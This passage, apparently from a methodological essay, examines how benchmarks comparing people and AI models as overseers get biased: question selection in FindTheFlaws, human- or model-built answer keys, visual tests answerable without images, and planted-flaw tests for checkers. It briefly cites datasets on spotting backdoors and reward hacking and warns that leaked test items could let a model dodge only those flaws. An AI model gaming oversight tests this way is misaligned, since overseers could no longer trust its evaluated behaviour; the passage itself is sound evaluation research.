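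Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, built their medical test partly in this way. They chose 319 exam questions so that a GPT-4 model was wrong on 80% of them, which is what guessing among five answers would produce. Clinicians matched the official answer on just over half. Anyone who compared 20% with 52% would conclude that clinicians were far better than the model at medical questions, but the selection had fixed the model's score in advance. (Recchia and colleagues wanted hard cases for studying oversight, not a comparison with doctors.)

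Removing questions that people fail has the opposite effect. Two clinicians answered each question, and Recchia and colleagues set aside the 97 on which neither matched the official answer. There was good reason to distrust those questions, since the official answer might be wrong or American and British practice might differ, but some may just have been hard. Removing all 97 raised the first clinician's score from 52% to 75% without any change in skill.

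Shi and colleagues' screening rule is milder because it applies to whole datasets. They tried a model on 100 to 200 items from each candidate dataset and accepted the dataset only if the model scored below 70%. This excluded a test of finding backdoors in programs, where the model scored 95.8%, and a test about reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring), where it scored 96%. The rule suits their question of whether people and models do better together, since people can't add much to a model that is almost always right.

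The same rule biases the answer to a different question, whether people or models are better at oversight. People and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did almost equally well on the accepted datasets, but the rule had removed the tasks on which models were strongest and set no matching limit on people's accuracy. To compare the two fairly, a tester would have to draw tasks from an overseer's actual work, including those that models have nearly solved.

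### When people or models write the answer key

An answer key based on human judgement can't give a model credit for seeing something that people miss. If ophthalmologists' guesses had been the answer key for judging sex from retinal photographs, a network that was always right would have scored about 50%.

Recchia and colleagues had experts review 4,843 sentences from model-written arguments about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammar. A sentence counted as flawed if at least two experts objected to it, and as ambiguous if only one did. Of the 2,786 sentences that drew an objection, 890 (32%) were ambiguous. Some of those objections must be mistakes, but others may be real flaws that one expert was better at seeing. A sentence with a flaw that no expert noticed counts as correct, so a model that found the flaw would be scored as raising a false alarm.

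Models can also bias an answer key. 科技行者's *霍普金斯大学与StepFun联手，打造能真正"看懂"图片的AI评估标准* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes PerceptionRubrics, a test of how accurately models describe images. Three models wrote descriptions of each image, criticised one another's and tried to agree on one, which human experts then checked. The researchers dropped any image on which the models still disagreed after two rounds, which made the key more reliable but removed images that strong models perceive differently. Of the 10,718 details the test checks, models often get 6,665 wrong, and none were chosen for being hard for people.

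### Visual tests that models can pass without looking

Even with a sound answer key, a right answer on a visual test may not come from the picture. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of 2025 the questions from six benchmarks without the images and without saying that anything was missing. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy, and they often described the missing image in detail.

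Those percentages are not adjusted for lucky guesses. A model that scored 80% on yes-or-no questions with images and 50% by guessing without them would keep 62.5% of its accuracy. Asadi and colleagues provide stronger evidence from a second experiment, in which they trained a small text-only model on the public questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On questions outside its training data, the model beat the frontier models and scored more than 10% higher on average than radiologists, even though it could not receive the X-rays.

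Some questions about images can be answered from the text alone. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) cites one about the colour of a sidewalk, where grey is the obvious guess, and one about oxaloacetate, which anyone who knows biochemistry will connect with the Krebs cycle. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracy of 66.7% on the diagram questions of AI2D and 51.2% on the college-level questions of MMMU.

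Other clues come from designers' habits when generating questions. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* that over half the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding, have the answer "2". When a CV-Bench question asks whether books or something else is closer, the books are closer in 60 of 64 cases.

To measure how much a model could learn from such patterns, Brown and colleagues split a benchmark's questions into five parts. They trained a text-only model on four parts, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each part. Training raised its score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 on CV-Bench, but lowered it by 0.7 on MMMU. GPT-4o still answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the images, so models probably answer these questions using subject knowledge rather than the designers' habits.

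Tests of whether a model recognises an unanswerable question can have the same weakness. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) found two sets in which the wording alone separated answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly, because the designers had created the unanswerable ones by removing answer options or using standard phrases.

Designers can remove the questions that are easiest to answer without looking, but this changes what the test measures. Brown and colleagues removed 54% of the questions in VSI-Bench, a video benchmark. The score of a model trained on similar questions fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it. The gap between the two scores grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, so the remaining questions depended more on the video. But the cuts were uneven, removing 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2.3%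 of the easy ones. Any such change in the mix of questions could reorder models that have different strengths.

Some benchmarks are harder to pass without the images. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), removing the image lowered accuracy on the basic questions by 34 to 61 points. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that seven open models fell to near chance on three benchmarks when given no image.

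Yet Lan and colleagues also found that the models did not depend much on the relevant part of the image. In one benchmark, the question is whether an object is present. Qwen3-VL-32B answered yes for 96% of the objects that were there, and still answered yes for 90% after the researchers blacked them out. The black patches kept the objects' outlines, so a person might have recognised some of them too. When black boxes hid the outlines as well, the model still answered yes for 74%. When the researchers replaced the object with a different one, six models answered yes between 27% and 63% of the time, although the right answer was always no.

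A test therefore needs several controls. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) presents a Polish benchmark and includes one run without the images and another without the questions. Lan and colleagues' results suggest adding a run in which only the relevant detail changes. The instructions also matter. Asadi and colleagues found that models did markedly worse when told to guess than when given no hint that the image was missing, so an image-free run that tells models to guess will make a benchmark look harder to answer without the images than it is.

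If the aim is to compare people with models, people should take the reduced versions too. Like models, radiologists can guess from how common each disease is, so they may also do well without the X-ray. A score with images is a fair measure of sight only to the extent that it exceeds what the same person or model scores without them.

### Searching for disagreement

Testing with ordinary pictures is an inefficient way to find out how perceivers differ. If two networks agree on 97% of pictures, a test with 1,000 pictures contains only 30 on which people's answers can match one network better than the other.

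Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) made images, called controversial stimuli, on which networks disagree. They started with an arbitrary image and adjusted its pixels until one network classified it with confidence as, say, a 3 and another as a 7. The two networks cannot both be right about what people will see, so each image helps to distinguish between them. People's judgements of these digits best matched a network that recognises a digit by trying to generate it, although no network predicted people's judgements as well as other people's judgements did. Wei and colleagues later used a similar search to find digits on which people disagree.

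Feather and colleagues (2023) searched for differences that a single network ignores. They used metamers, a term from colour science for lights that look identical to people but have different mixtures of wavelengths. To make a metamer for a network, they recorded the network's internal activity in response to a natural picture or sound. They then adjusted random noise until it produced almost the same activity, so that the network treated the two as the same. When they matched activity in a network's late stages, people often could not recognise the result. Other networks often couldn't either, which means that much of what a network ignores is peculiar to that network. Metamers made from adversarially trained networks were easier for people to recognise.

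People can tell metamers apart when a network cannot, and the reverse is true of adversarial examples. Testing only with metamers would therefore reveal only the network's blind spots, while testing only with changes invisible to people would reveal differences that people miss, whether or not those differences are worth detecting.

Both methods require access to a network's internal workings, which developers of commercial models rarely give. A simpler method is to show two perceivers many ordinary items, keep those on which they disagree, and check each one against an instrument or a later outcome. When there are only two possible answers, exactly one perceiver is right on each item kept, so the selection favours neither in advance. None of these methods shows how common such disagreements are in ordinary work. They are better suited to finding kinds of flaw, which a tester can then look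 for in realistic material.

### Testing overseers with known flaws

*FindTheFlaws* contains realistic material of this sort. It has long solutions to difficult problems, some sound and others with errors that people have confirmed and described.

| Subject | Origin of the flaws |
|---|---|
| Theorems in mathematics, physics and finance | GPT-4 planted them, and the researchers checked them |
| Graduate-level science | GPT-4 drafted them, and experts made most of them harder to spot |
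| Programming | GPT-4 planted bugs, and test runs confirmed them |
| Medical exam questions | GPT-4 made them while answering |
| Law, surgery and Lojban | Two older OpenAI models made them while arguing for set answers |

Recchia and colleagues ask the checker to say whether a solution is flawed and, if it is, to identify the error. Identifying the error matters because a checker who guesses at random will judge about half the solutions correctly when half are flawed, and one who rejects a solution for the wrong reason has not found the flaw. Looking only at final answers isn't enough either, because in four of the theorem problems the planted error left the answer correct.

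Planted flaws can leave traces, much as question templates do. In the programming set, people wrote all the sound programs and GPT-4 had edited all the flawed ones, so a checker might learn to recognise the editing instead of the bug. Designers could test for this using Brown and colleagues' method, which trains a simple classifier on surface features such as length and wording. If the classifier can tell flawed work from sound work, a checker could do the same without understanding the work.

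The set of flaws should also not depend on only one side's ability to notice them. In three of the five subjects, a model supplied the first version of each flaw, and in the other two, people had to recognise a flaw for it to count. A more balanced test would include flaws that people found and models missed, flaws that models found and people later confirmed, and flaws revealed by test runs, records or later events. Only the last group can include flaws that neither side would have noticed.

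The table below shows how the results might look for 100 flaws of each kind and 400 pieces of sound work. The percentages are invented.

| Kind of flaw | How testers know of it | Person | Model | Either | Either, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong size or position in a description of a picture | People found it | 90 | 40 | 93 | 91 |
| Claim that the cited source doesn't support | A model found it and people confirmed it | 60 | 85 | 92 | 70 |
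| Bug that appears only in rare cases | Test runs | 20 | 65 | 70 | 66 |
| Missed sign of disease in a scan | Later diagnosis | 0 | 70 | 70 | 69 |
| *Sound work wrongly flagged* | Long expert review | 5 | 10 | 14 | 14 |

Replacing the person with the model would more than halve the catch rate for mistakes about pictures, even though the model has the higher average over the four kinds of flaw (65% against 42.5%). On scans, the person adds only false alarms. Separate rows show both results, which a single score would hide, and organisations can weight the rows by how often each kind of flaw occurs in their own work and how much harm it does.

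Each row needs enough flaws to support a conclusion. If a person catches none of 10, their true catch rate could plausibly be as high as 26%. If they catch none of 100, it is probably below 3%, which is much better evidence of a blind spot.

Overseers should take the test under working conditions, without a warning that flaws are common. In the medical set, Recchia and colleagues began telling clinicians partway through that the model did poorly on these questions. The clinician who answered every question then agreed with the model 57.6% of the time, down from 69.1%, and matched the official answer more often. The other clinicians, who shared the questions among them, hardly changed. An overseer who expects half of the work to be flawed may therefore catch more flaws than one who rarely sees any. Testers can reduce this effect by mixing a few flawed items into ordinary work.

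The last column of the table comes from a second test, run after the model that produces the work has had more training. Testers would learn little from repeating the original test, because neither the overseers nor the flaws in that test have changed. But the model's mistakes may have changed, both in their mix and in how hard each kind is to spot. In the invented example, the two checkers together originally caught 92% of unsupported claims. After training, the claims are more convincing and the checkers catch only 70%. That drop accounts for most of the fall in the average over the four kinds of flaw, from about 81% to 74%.

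For the second test, testers have to find flaws in the new work that the usual overseers may have missed, so they need to examine a random sample much more closely than anyone could examine everything. The clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* spent a median of 29 minutes on each question and could look things up online. Some of these flaws may not fit any existing row, and testers should give those their own row. Testers also need to keep the test items out of the model's training, or the model may learn to avoid those particular flaws while still making others like them.
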